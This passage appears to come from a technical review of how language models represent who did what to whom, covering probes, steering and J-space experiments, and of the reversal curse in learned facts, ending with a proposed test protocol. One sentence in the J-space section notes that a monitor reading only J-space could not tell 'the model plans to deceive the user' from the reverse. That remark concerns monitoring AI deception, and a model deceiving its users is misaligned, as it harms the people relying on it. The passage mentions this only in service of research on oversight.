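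A probe's weights are often a poor direction to push along. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the best linear probe has weights Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two average states and Σ describes how the components vary together within each group. These weights cancel interference from unrelated features, as (1, −1) did in the invented example for truth probes, where the averages differed along (2, 0). The best layer for pushing can also differ from the best layer for reading. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that reading works best once the representation has settled, but pushing works best earlier, before the model commits to a token. In MiniCPM, one of its models, pushing worked best later than this account predicts.

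A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so the push along r should be compared with pushes of the same length along other directions. These include a random direction, a direction fitted after shuffling the labels "agent" and "patient", and a direction fitted for someone the sentence doesn't mention. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* instead matches pushes by how much they change predictions on neutral text, but notes that this doesn't guarantee they disrupt the task equally.

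A push can also fail because it is too weak or because the measured rate is already at its minimum or maximum. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but weak pushes along a truth direction had no effect. The model's rate of truthful answers was already zero, so only an increase could have shown up.

### Removing a subspace

The third method deletes information. The experimenter chooses a set of directions and subtracts the part of the state that lies along them. In the invented states (5, 3, 1) and (5, 3, −1) from an earlier section, the last component records the roles. Removing it leaves (5, 3, 0) for both sentences, so a model that relied on that component could no longer tell the sentences apart.

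Two controls help interpret a drop in performance. The first removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, which shows how much any removal of that size lowers performance. The second uses an equally difficult task about the same people but not their roles, which shows whether the model has lost only the role information or can no longer track the doctor at all.

### J-space

Dawlah and colleagues applied pushing and removal to J-space, a part of the hidden state that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. J-space links hidden states to words that the model is disposed to output, now or later in the text.

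To find it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the state h at layer ℓ affects the final layer's states at that token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final states into word scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and this set of vectors is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Moving a state along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider". Together the vectors could describe any state, so Gurnee and colleagues combine only a few at a time, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. A state's J-space component is the closest approximation to it within these limits.

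This component is small but influential. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". Swapping the "spider" and "ant" components changed the answer to "6". Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar prompts. In another test, J-space held 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical concept's vector. Swapping in that part of another concept's vector put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was swapped instead.

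The evidence on other models is mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B. *J-Lens* tested the method on two small versions of GPT-2 and found that it did worse than the older logit lens, which skips the J step, at 33 of 34 layers.

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether J-space also records how the active concepts fit together.

### Six hundred families of sentences

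To test whether J-space records roles, Dawlah and colleagues paired doctor with nurse, teacher with student, and driver with passenger. They used each pair in four constructions: active or passive, cleft ("it was the doctor who..."), relative clause, and dative, which concerns giving and receiving. Each combination of pair and construction had 50 families of four sentences, for a total of 600 families and 2,400 sentences.

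The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, where "IT" means further trained to follow instructions. After each sentence, the model completed an answer to a question about the agent. The researchers recorded the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(target) / P(other person). In their worked example, the question is "Who treated someone?", the target is the doctor and the other person is a lawyer.

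| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| "The doctor treated the lawyer." | agent | 8.75 |
| "The lawyer was treated by the doctor." | agent | 8.37 |
| "The doctor was treated by the lawyer." | patient | −1.00 |
| "The lawyer treated the doctor." | patient | −2.38 |

The sign is right in all four cases, so the model distinguishes role from position here. It is far more confident when the doctor is the agent, which suggests some preference for "doctor" regardless of role.

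### Reading roles at the end of the sentence

The researchers fitted linear probes to four versions of the hidden state, taken about three quarters of the way through each model. One was the full state. Another was its J-space component, using 16 J-lens vectors. The others were the remainder after subtracting that component, and a projection onto 16 random dimensions. These are the accuracies at the last token of the sentence, with training and test sentences about the same pair of people:

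| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| full state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| state without J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| 16 random dimensions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

A linear probe on the full state does very well. If the state were only a sum of position-marked nouns plus a vector for the construction, the probe could get at most three in four sentences right. These models must therefore have combined word order with construction by the end of the sentence, at least for these people. An untrained copy of each model would again be a useful control.

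J-space does poorly, but its score of 0.573 is clearly above chance (0.5) with 600 families, even if each family counts as a single observation. The comparison with the random dimensions is also inexact, because those dimensions are the same for every sentence, whereas the 16 J-lens vectors are selected anew for each one. A linear probe may therefore find it harder to detect a consistent difference between agent and patient in J-space.

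The researchers tried to raise the J-space score with other probes. A quadratic probe reached only 0.522 on Qwen and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B, at the noun instead of the end of the sentence. Adjusting the probe's penalty on large weights raised J-space to 0.645 at best, but it also raised the random dimensions to between 0.678 and 0.724. Another check, which repeated the comparison with new random dimensions and at other layers, is less useful. Several of its accuracies for Gemma-3-12B are about 0.32, and when both sources score well below chance, comparing them is weak evidence of which holds more information about roles.

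A more serious problem is that the question came after the sentence, so the model's states within the sentence could not reflect it. Gurnee and colleagues found that what enters J-space depends on the task. They put a question before a passage, and "past" appeared in J-space when they asked when the events happened but not when they asked for the next word, even though the model used the tense correctly both times. Roles might also enter J-space only when the model is asked about them. Asking "Who treated someone?" before the sentence would test this.

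As things stand, a monitor that read only J-space would probably respond much the same way to "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model".

### Word pairs the probe has not seen

The near-perfect scores all come from probes trained and tested on the same people, so probes could reach these scores even if the model had no general code for agents. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also trained probes on two of the pairs and tested them on the third.

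At the end of the sentence, the probes usually gave the opposite of the right answer. Accuracy was 0.283 for the full state, 0.281 for the state without J-space and 0.320 for J-space. If the probes had only been missing information, accuracy would have been about 0.5, the same as guessing.

Codes that are specific to each pair can produce this. Suppose, as an invented example, that the state when the target is the agent minus the state when the target is the patient is

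- (2, −1, −1) for the doctor and nurse;
- (−1, 2, −1) for the teacher and student;
- (−1, −1, 2) for the driver and passenger.

A separate probe for each pair would classify that pair perfectly. A probe trained on the doctors and teachers could have the sum of their differences, (1, 1, −2), as its weights. Both training differences then score 3, so the probe gets both pairs right. The driver's difference scores −1 − 1 − 4 = −6, so the probe reverses every answer about the driver.

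There is no evidence that the models' codes have this exact pattern. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing setup because it affected every version of the state. The J-space accuracy was 0.320 in all three models, which also points to the sentences or labels rather than any one model. But they don't identify the fault, and the same sentences and labels produced the near-perfect scores. Because of this failure, they made the same-pair test their main one, although they explain in their method section that the held-out-pair test is the one that shows whether role information generalises.

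The scores of 0.975 to 0.989 therefore show only that the state at the end of the sentence distinguishes who did what for pairs the probe has trained on. They don't show that "doctor as agent" and "driver as agent" share a component, and the held-out test gives no evidence of one at that token. With only three pairs, the test is also weak evidence about people in general.

At the noun itself, probes transferred to the held-out pair better:

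| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| full state | 0.594 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| state without J-space | 0.626 | 0.603 | 0.605 |
| 16 random dimensions | 0.713 | 0.613 | 0.575 |
| J-space | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.510 |

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the full state contains a general direction for roles at this token, but the evidence is weak. When the doctor comes first, as in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", the model has read only "The doctor" by this token. The two states are therefore identical, and no probe can do better than 50% on these sentences. Any accuracy above 50% must come from sentences in which the doctor comes second. If the other constructions work the same way, an overall accuracy of 0.594 to 0.644 means about 0.69 to 0.79 on that half.

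On that half, a probe can use the words just before the noun. In "by the doctor", the doctor is the agent, and in "treated the doctor", the doctor is the patient. A probe that only detected "by" would still work on "driver" and "teacher", even if it hadn't found a role shared across constructions. Testing the probe on a construction it wasn't trained on would help show whether it detects the role or just the nearby words.

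### The binding score

For the pushes, Dawlah and colleagues needed a measure that would not count a general preference for the word "doctor" as a change of role. They averaged the log-odds over the two positions, separately for the doctor as agent and the doctor as patient, and used the gap between the two averages. In the worked example, the averages are 8.56 and −1.69, so the gap is 10.25.

Call the original gap G₀, the gap after a push towards agent G₊, and the gap after a push towards patient G₋. The binding score is

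−[(G₊ − G₀) + (G₋ − G₀)] / 2 = G₀ − (G₊ + G₋) / 2

If a push adds 1 to the log-odds of "doctor" in every sentence, and the opposite push subtracts 1, the gap stays at 10.25 and the score is 0. Now suppose that pushing towards agent adds 3 where the doctor is the patient but only 1 where the doctor is already the agent, and that the opposite push subtracts 3 where the doctor is the agent but only 1 where the doctor is already the patient. Both gaps shrink to 8.25, and the score is 2.

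The researchers mainly pushed the model's state along a gradient direction, the one that most increases the model's preference for one name over the other as the answer. They averaged this direction over sentences in which the target was the agent and sentences in which it was the patient. They also tried the difference between average states, but at the end of the sentence that direction varied too much from sample to sample to meet their standard, and pushing along it did not shift the answer.

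The gradient direction did change the answers of the Gemma models. In one comparison on Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards agent moved the log-odds by 0.94, pushing towards patient moved them by −0.99, and a random push moved them by −0.01. Qwen's answers showed no such pattern. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the researchers tried three strengths at the noun:

| Strength c | Size of the change in the answer | Binding score | Binding score, push for an absent person |
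|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.0134 | −0.0161 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.0568 | −0.0561 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.1809 | −0.2161 |

The scores were negative, so the pushes slightly widened the gap. More importantly, pushing along the direction for a chef or a farmer who was not in the sentence had about the same effect. The scores were also no better than the controls on Gemma-3-12B (−0.0140, against −0.0308 for an absent person) and Qwen (−0.0006 against −0.0046). Dawlah and colleagues conclude that these directions steer what the model reports about roles but not how it binds people to them.

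### Why the steering result is ambiguous

A push that doesn't affect binding is informative only if the edit could have affected it. The researchers checked their editing method by exchanging the J-lens components of two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should make the model name the other person. They required the new word's probability to change by at least 0.05, but it changed by only 0.0012 in Qwen, 0.0048 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.0001 in Gemma-3-27B-IT. They acknowledge that the directions may have nothing to do with binding, or that the edits may have been too weak to affect it.

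Gurnee and colleagues made their successful exchanges at every token and across a band of layers, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited only one token at one layer, so the model could still get the original information from other tokens. McCoy and colleagues' tensor product edits suggest that this limitation matters for roles, because editing a single word's state worked much less well when the edit changed the word's role. The layer Dawlah and colleagues edited, at about 75% of the model's depth, may also have been too late for some of the information.

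The binding score can be 0 even when a push changes the number that the model uses to answer. Suppose a model stores a number x, equal to 1 when the doctor is the agent and −1 when the doctor is the patient, and answers with log-odds of 5x. A push that adds 0.5 to x raises the log-odds by 2.5 in every sentence, so the gap stays at 10 and the binding score is 0. The score is positive only if pushing the doctor towards a role has less effect when the doctor already has that role.

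The test therefore cannot separate a push on the doctor's role from a push on the word "doctor" if both have the same effect in every sentence. Adding a second question, "Who was treated?", would help. A push that makes the doctor more of an agent should make the model less likely to answer "doctor", while a push that only promotes the word should make that answer more likely.

For future experiments, Dawlah and colleagues suggest a different check, which is to copy in the state from the sentence with opposite roles. This would show how far any edit at that token and layer can move the answer. At the noun, the check would work only when the noun comes second, because the two states are identical when the noun comes first.

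### Removing J-space

In the removal test, the researchers deleted the part of the state along its ten most active J-lens vectors, again at one layer and one token. They compared the role question with a recall question about which person fits a professional cue. They calculated the fraction of the original log-odds margin lost on each question, then subtracted the recall loss from the role loss. For example, if the margin fell by 25% on roles and 10% on recall, the binding-specific deficit would be 0.15.

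| Model | Token | Role accuracy before and after | Deficit, J-space | Deficit, random subspace | Passed the check on recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | noun | 0.790, 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 | yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | end | 0.790, 0.792 | 0.000 | −0.007 | no |
| Gemma-3-12B | noun | 0.883, 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 | no |
| Gemma-3-12B | end | 0.883, 0.883 | 0.008 | 0.001 | yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | noun | 0.990, 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 | yes |
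| Gemma-3-27B-IT | end | 0.990, 0.991 | −0.001 | 0.000 | yes |

The clear positive result is at the noun in Gemma-3-27B-IT, where the deficit was 0.275 (95% confidence interval 0.262 to 0.288). Removing a random subspace changed the state by a similar amount but did almost no harm. Two other versions of the lens gave deficits of 0.299 and 0.280. One of them was the R-lens, which Dawlah and colleagues describe as finding relations. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) introduced it as a version of the J-lens that differs only in how it calculates the derivatives. Like the J-lens, it reads out words, so its similar result does not show that a lens for relations would give the same result.

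Removing J-space at the noun could have lowered accuracy even if J-space doesn't store the role there. When the target comes first, its role isn't yet determined, so the removal could have damaged something the model needs later to work out who did what. Accuracy fell to 0.740, which is about what one would expect if the model failed on one of the four kinds of sentence and still handled the other three. Separate results for each position and role would show whether this happened.

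Dawlah and colleagues count Gemma-3-12B as showing no damage specific to binding, but its deficit at the noun was 0.273, almost the same as in the larger model. They set this deficit aside because role and recall accuracy were not within 0.02 of each other. That check uses accuracy before any removal, so it should not depend on which token they later edit, yet the model passed at the end of the sentence and failed at the noun. The random removal also did more harm in this model, so the result is hard to interpret, but it is not evidence that J-space doesn't matter there. Qwen is a better negative case. It passed the check at the noun, and removing J-space did not harm its answers, even though this changed its state about five times as much as the random removal did.

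The two Gemma models differ in size and in instruction tuning, so if only the larger one depends on J-space, either difference could be the reason. Qwen3.6-27B is about as large as the affected model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, and its model card lists both pre-training and post-training. Since Qwen was not affected, neither size nor further training is enough to make a model depend on J-space for roles. If Qwen were a base model without post-training, as Dawlah and colleagues describe it, tuning would be a natural explanation for why only Gemma-3-27B-IT was affected. Repeating the removal on the version of Gemma-3-27B without instruction tuning would separate the effects of size and tuning within the Gemma family.

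## Testing learned facts in the reverse direction

In the binding experiments, models answered questions about a sentence in the prompt. Models also answer from facts they learned in training, and there they can fail in the opposite way, by depending on word order that doesn't change the claim. In a reversal test, researchers train a model on a fact in one direction, such as "Philip II is the father of Alexander", and then test it in the other, for example by having it complete "Alexander is a son of".

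It is easy to confuse this with a role swap, because both tests exchange the names:

| | Role swap | Reversal test |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | "A is the father of B" | "A is the father of B" |
| Second claim | "B is the father of A" | "B is a son of A" |
| Same fact? | no | yes |
| What the model should do | tell the claims apart | recover the second from the first |
| How it fails | it ignores order that matters | it depends on order that doesn't matter |

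A model can pass either test and fail the other. If it stored only an association between Philip and Alexander, it would correctly complete "Alexander is a son of" with "Philip", but it would also complete "Alexander is the father of" with "Philip". If it stored the sentence as a fixed string, like an entry in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, it could distinguish the sentence from its swapped version and still fail to complete "Alexander is a son of" correctly.

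### Fictional composers and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random to create facts that could not have been in any model's training data, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'". Every training sentence put the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can appear in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order used.

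After training GPT-3 further on these sentences, the researchers asked about the first two groups with new wordings. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

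The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

An exact-match score of zero could hide partial learning, since the correct name might have become more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong one, for people whose names had come before their descriptions in training. They found no significant difference across three training runs at each of four model sizes. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one. This may be because they drew the random names from the whole training set, which included people whose names the model had learned to produce after a description.

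Other settings, a larger dataset and a different model, Llama-1, did not help. Still, the negative result comes from only 30 facts. With no successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to about 12%, although the use of several wordings and training runs makes a rate that high less likely.

A second experiment used real people and no extra training. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs. They then asked for the child of each parent. GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. It named the right child for 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. (The caption of a chart in the paper gives 28%.)

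The two percentages are calculated from different sets of pairs, because the second round included only pairs that GPT-4 had answered correctly in the first. This selection favours the child-to-parent direction, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. The Llama-1 models were also much better at naming the parent, and their answers weren't used to choose the pairs. Berglund and colleagues call this experiment tentative, because they could not check how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data.

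### The same fact in the prompt

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 answers correctly when it is given "A is B" and then asked who B is. Only the source of the fact has changed. Since the model can reverse a fact it has just read, its failure when the fact is not in the prompt must come from what training stored or how the model retrieves it.

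Attention makes this plausible. When the fact is in the prompt, the name A is among the earlier tokens, and attention can carry it to the position where the model has to produce it. Otherwise, the model has to retrieve A from its weights with only B as a cue.

However, a correct answer when the prompt states the fact is weaker evidence of reading than it seems. In Berglund and colleagues' version, the sentence just before each question stated the fact, so a model could copy the right name from it. Stating several facts before the question, with some people in both roles, would rule this out.

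### When "B is A" does not follow

One objection to the test is that "B is A" often doesn't follow from "A is B". "Socrates is a philosopher" gives no reason to answer "Socrates" when someone asks for a philosopher. To avoid this problem, Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit exactly one person, so that "is" expresses identity, which is symmetric. The questions about real parents can have more than one correct answer, because a parent can have several children. A model that named a celebrity's sibling would be marked wrong even though its answer was true.

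A related objection is that language models learn to predict text, not to state truths, so a model might have inferred "B is A" without saying it. Berglund and colleagues accept that their test can't exclude this. They reply that people vary the order in which they state a fact, so a text that contains "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely to appear elsewhere. A good predictor of text should therefore raise the probability of the reversed sentence, whether or not it has inferred that B is A.

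Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, define the test in a way that answers the first objection. The model is trained on a fact, "A R B", and the experimenter specifies a valid converse, "B R⁻¹ A", where R⁻¹ is the converse relation. The model passes if it can predict A from B and R⁻¹. When no valid converse exists, swapping the names tests for what they call over-reversal, in which the model reverses a claim it should not.

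A training method could improve reversal scores just by making the model associate any two names in both directions. The model would then also accept the false claim "Alexander is the father of Philip II". To detect this over-reversal, a reversal test also needs a role-swap control, which checks whether the model rejects such claims.

### What next-token training rewards

The usual explanation starts from the quantity that training minimises. For the sentence "A R B", the loss is

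−log P(A) − log P(R | A) − log P(B | A, R).

1. The first term rewards the model for predicting A, but only from whatever came before the sentence.
2. The second rewards it for predicting the relation from A.
3. The third rewards it for predicting B from A and the relation.

The reverse question depends on P(A | B, R⁻¹), which is not in the loss. Berglund and colleagues call the resulting update "myopic". It may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but nothing trains the model to add information about A to its representation of B.

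Jeon and colleagues work out the simplest case, a one-layer model that learns the two-token text "A B". The model has a table of weights with one column for each token it can read and one row for each it can predict. Training raises the entry in column A and row B and lowers the rest of column A. Column B doesn't change, because the model never has to predict anything after reading B. If all the weights start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B stays at 1 divided by the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, that is 0.00002, the same as for every other token.

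Real text continues after B, so a large model learns something about what follows B. It learns to produce A there only if A appears after B in the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even training on the entire internet would not solve the problem, because most things are mentioned rarely. A fact that appears only a few times may well appear in only one order.

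Models trained with a different loss do better on reversed facts, as expected if the loss causes the failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) likewise reports that reversal requires training the model to predict A.

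Newer next-token models still struggle to recall facts in reverse. Jeon and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5 4B, a small model designed for reasoning, on facts about parents and children. When they trained it only from parent to child, it scored 99% in that direction and 3% in reverse. When they trained it only from child to parent, it scored 100% and 1%. Results from models of this size don't show how well larger models would recall facts in reverse.

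### A block of weights that stays at zero

The model in Jeon and colleagues' example has no relation token, so nothing marks the question as asking for a converse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer that does have a relation token.

The model reads a name and a relation and predicts another name. It trains only on forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Ma and colleagues fix the attention so that the name and the relation get equal weight. They give each name its own vector, unrelated to the others, and make the vector for "wife" the exact negative of the vector for "husband", so the model doesn't have to learn that the relations are converses.

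The prediction depends on one matrix of weights, the product of two smaller matrices that the model learns. Many matrices would fit the training facts. Ma and colleagues build on an earlier result about which one gradient descent, the usual training procedure, approaches. Apart from overall scale, it is the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, a measure of its size) among those that put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one by a fixed margin.

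Their proof covers any number of couples from two upwards, provided that there is a single best matrix. For two couples, Alice and Bob and Carol and Dan, their solution comes out as follows, multiplied by 12 to remove the fractions:

| Predicted name | Read "Alice" | Read "Carol" | Read "Bob" | Read "Dan" | Read "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
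| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To score each answer, add the column for the name to the column for the relation. For Alice's husband, the scores are

- Alice: −1 − 2 = −3
- Carol: −1 − 2 = −3
- Bob: 7 + 2 = 9
- Dan: −5 + 2 = −3

Bob wins by the same margin over everyone else. For Bob's wife, add Bob's column to the negative of the "husband" column:

- Alice: 0 + 2 = 2
- Carol: 0 + 2 = 2
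- Bob: 0 − 2 = −2
- Dan: 0 − 2 = −2

The model correctly scores the wives above the husbands, but it gives Alice and Carol the same score. To break the tie, it would need a larger weight from Bob to Alice than from Bob to Carol. Both weights are in the upper-right block, where every entry is zero. Nonzero entries there would increase the nuclear norm without improving the answer to any training question, so training leaves the block at zero.

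Ma and colleagues checked the theorem by training such a model on ten pairs. The weights matched the prediction, and the model ranked the correct reverse answers about as low as before training.

The zeros result from this training data, and the same model can store the reverse facts. Ma and colleagues added items that map each name to itself, and proved that the block's entries then become nonzero and the model answers the reverse questions. With reworded items, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", a billion-parameter language model's accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to about 50%. None of the added items includes the fact that Bob's wife is Alice, but they do train the model to predict the name Alice.

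We can also infer little from the theorem about how large models store facts, because in these models names share tokens, attention is not fixed, and a fact can pass through dozens of layers.

### Order bias or ignorance of the converse

The theorem assumes that the model has learned that "wife" is the converse of "husband". A real model might fail a reversal test because it has not learned this, or because of the order of training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate these two explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*.

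They trained models like GPT-2 from scratch on artificial texts about people with random names. For most of these people, the texts gave each family relation in both directions, so the models could learn that fathers have sons. For 500 further sets of facts, they gave only one direction, always in the form "A is the father of B". They then asked questions that varied the order of the names and the relation separately:

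| Question after training on "A is the father of B" | Answer | Names in the trained order? | Needs the converse relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is the father of whom?" | B | yes | no |
| "Who is the son of A?" | B | yes | yes |
| "Who is the father of B?" | A | no | no |
| "B is the son of whom?" | A | no | yes |

The order of the names mattered most. Under suitable training conditions, the models correctly answered over 95% of questions like the second one, although no text had said that B was A's son. They were far less accurate on questions that gave B and asked for A, including the third, which uses the same relation as the training text.

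The gap between the trained and reversed orders was similar for friends and for fathers and sons, even though "friend" is symmetric. Reversing "A is a friend of B" only requires swapping the names, while reversing "father" also requires changing the word to "son". Zhu and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from a bias towards the trained order, not from a failure to learn converse relations.

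The first half of this conclusion is well supported. If ignorance of converses had caused the failures, the models should have done well on friends and on the third question in the table.

The evidence that the models know the converse is weaker. The way the researchers sampled the names suggests that each person appears in only one family fact. If so, B is the answer to "Who is the son of A?" and to every other question in the test about A's family. A model that had learned only to say B after A would answer them all correctly without knowing how fathers relate to sons. Asking "Who is the father of A?" would detect this, because B would be the wrong answer.

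Another result from the study strengthens this worry. With 2,000 training samples, accuracy on the learned facts exceeded 95%, but when the researchers put a fact about new people in the prompt and asked for its converse, accuracy stayed near zero. With 10,000 samples, accuracy on these prompts reached about 95%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have achieved this through shallow matching, since each prompt mentions only a few people.

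They also trained the models on facts about jobs, written both as "A's job is chef" and as "chef is the job of A". The models then answered the two kinds of question almost equally well. This shows that a next-token model can learn a fact in both directions if it reads the fact in both, which is different from inferring one direction from the other.

### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture instead that a transformer represents a person differently when it reads their name as a subject than when it is about to produce the name as an object, so what it learns about one representation does not transfer to the other.

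An invented example with two-component vectors shows why this would matter. Suppose a model predicts a husband by adding a vector for "husband" to the wife's vector. If Alice's vector is (1, 2) and the "husband" vector is (3, 0), training on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob moves Bob's vector to (4, 2). Suppose the model has also learned from other couples that the "wife" vector is (−3, 0). Its prediction for Bob's wife is then (4, 2) + (−3, 0) = (1, 2), which is Alice, so it has learned the reverse fact without training on it.

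If a model has two vectors for each person, one for reading the name and one for predicting it, then training on "Alice's husband is Bob" changes only the vector for reading "Alice" and the vector for predicting "Bob". The reverse question, "Who is Bob's wife?", uses the vector for reading "Bob" and the vector for predicting "Alice", which this training did not change.

Wang and Sun first represented each person and relation with a single learnable vector instead of a name made of tokens. They used six pairs of converse relations and two groups of people. They trained the model on every fact about the first group in both directions and every fact about the second in one direction, chosen at random. On the missing directions, ordinary transformers had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the correct answer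 always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

They then gave each person a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and trained the model to predict the tokens. Accuracy on the missing directions fell to 0.0%, regardless of the network's depth or whether it used the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens. Sharing these vectors is not enough to learn the missing directions, because the model builds its representation of a person from both tokens over several layers.

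They blame a second problem as well, which they call entanglement. People with similar names activate some of the same units, so an update meant for one person also changes the other. Let α and β be the activations for two people a and b. One training step with step size η changes the representation of a by

Δa = −η [(α · α) ∂L/∂a + (α · β) ∂L/∂b],

where L is the loss. With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), α · α is 2 and α · β is 1. The step therefore moves a twice as strongly for its own error as for the error about b. If the activations didn't overlap, the second term would be zero.

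To test the conjecture, Wang and Sun trained the model to predict the vector that its own lower layers compute when they read Bob's name, rather than the next token of the name. Reading and predicting then used the same representation, and the model could answer many of the reverse questions. It did worse as the network got deeper or as more people shared a first name or surname. With 20 people sharing each name, the deeper versions scored almost zero. Replacing part of the lower layers with a memory layer, which keeps the representations of different people apart, improved the results considerably. Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, which suggests that reading and predicting must share a representation before a memory layer can help.

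Wang and Sun showed that a consistent representation makes reversal possible in an artificial setting where they knew where to find each person's vector. They didn't examine the representations of models like GPT-4, so their results don't show whether inconsistency prevents those models from reversing facts.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. Next-token training doesn't directly reward the model for predicting A from B, but with a shared representation it could still learn the reverse fact as a by-product. The model in the one-layer theorem can't do this, because its matrix has a column for reading each name and a separate row for predicting it. In that model, the bias towards the trained order and the split between the two representations are the same fault. To decide between the explanations in a large model, an experimenter would have to make its representations of people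 more consistent without changing the order of its training data, then test whether reversal improved.

### A protocol for the reversal test

The following design combines the controls from these studies. It uses "mentors" and its converse, "is a student of", because any kind of person can fill either role.

1. Invent the people and link them in chains, such as "Oda mentors Brin" and "Brin mentors Tal", with at most one mentor and one student each. If someone asks who mentors Brin, the model has to choose between two names that both go with hers, so association alone can't give the answer. Before training, check that the model answers no better than chance.

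2. Show some chains in both directions, with "Oda mentors Brin" in one document and "Brin is a student of Oda" in another. These facts teach the converse and the form of the questions, so ignorance of either can't excuse a failure on the test facts.

3. Show the other chains in one direction only. Use "mentors" for half of them and "is a student of" for the rest, so that an effect of order does not depend on a single relation. Paraphrases need care. "Brin is mentored by Oda" keeps the roles but reverses the names, and a single such sentence would give the model the order that the experimenter means to withhold. The documents also shouldn't return to the first name after giving the second.

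4. Test the trained direction first, with new wordings. If the model can't say whom Oda mentors, its failure in the other direction means nothing.

5. Ask all four kinds of question in the table above, with mentors and students in place of fathers and sons. After training on "mentors", the crucial question is who mentors Brin. "Oda" is correct. "Tal" means that the model has produced the name it learned to say after "Brin" and ignored the role.

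6. Record the log-probability of the correct name as well as the answer. Compare it with the names of other people who appeared equally often and in the same position, which avoids the possible flaw in Berglund and colleagues' comparison.

7. Put a chain of new people in the prompt and ask the same questions. New names prevent the model from using its memory, and a chain gives it more than one name to choose from. Repeat this with the trained facts, to check that the extra training hasn't damaged the model's ability to read them.

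8. Use at least 200 test facts from separate chains. With no successes on 200, the 95% interval extends only to about 2%, compared with 12% for 30 facts. Facts from the same chain share a person, so they don't count as independent.

A model shows the reversal curse if it does well in steps 4 and 7 but gives the correct name no more probability than the other names in step 6. If it also fails when the facts are in the prompt, the problem may be in how it processes the sentence, which the tests in the earlier sections are better suited to check.

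## Whether cures for the reversal curse produce one fact or two

Suppose a model trained on "Oda mentors Brin" can also answer "Who mentors Brin?" It may have stored one fact that it can use in both directions, or two separate entries, one for each direction. It would pass a reversal test either way. The difference matters when the fact changes, because an edit could correct only one of two entries, and the model would still give the old answer in the other direction.

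### What each cure makes the model predict

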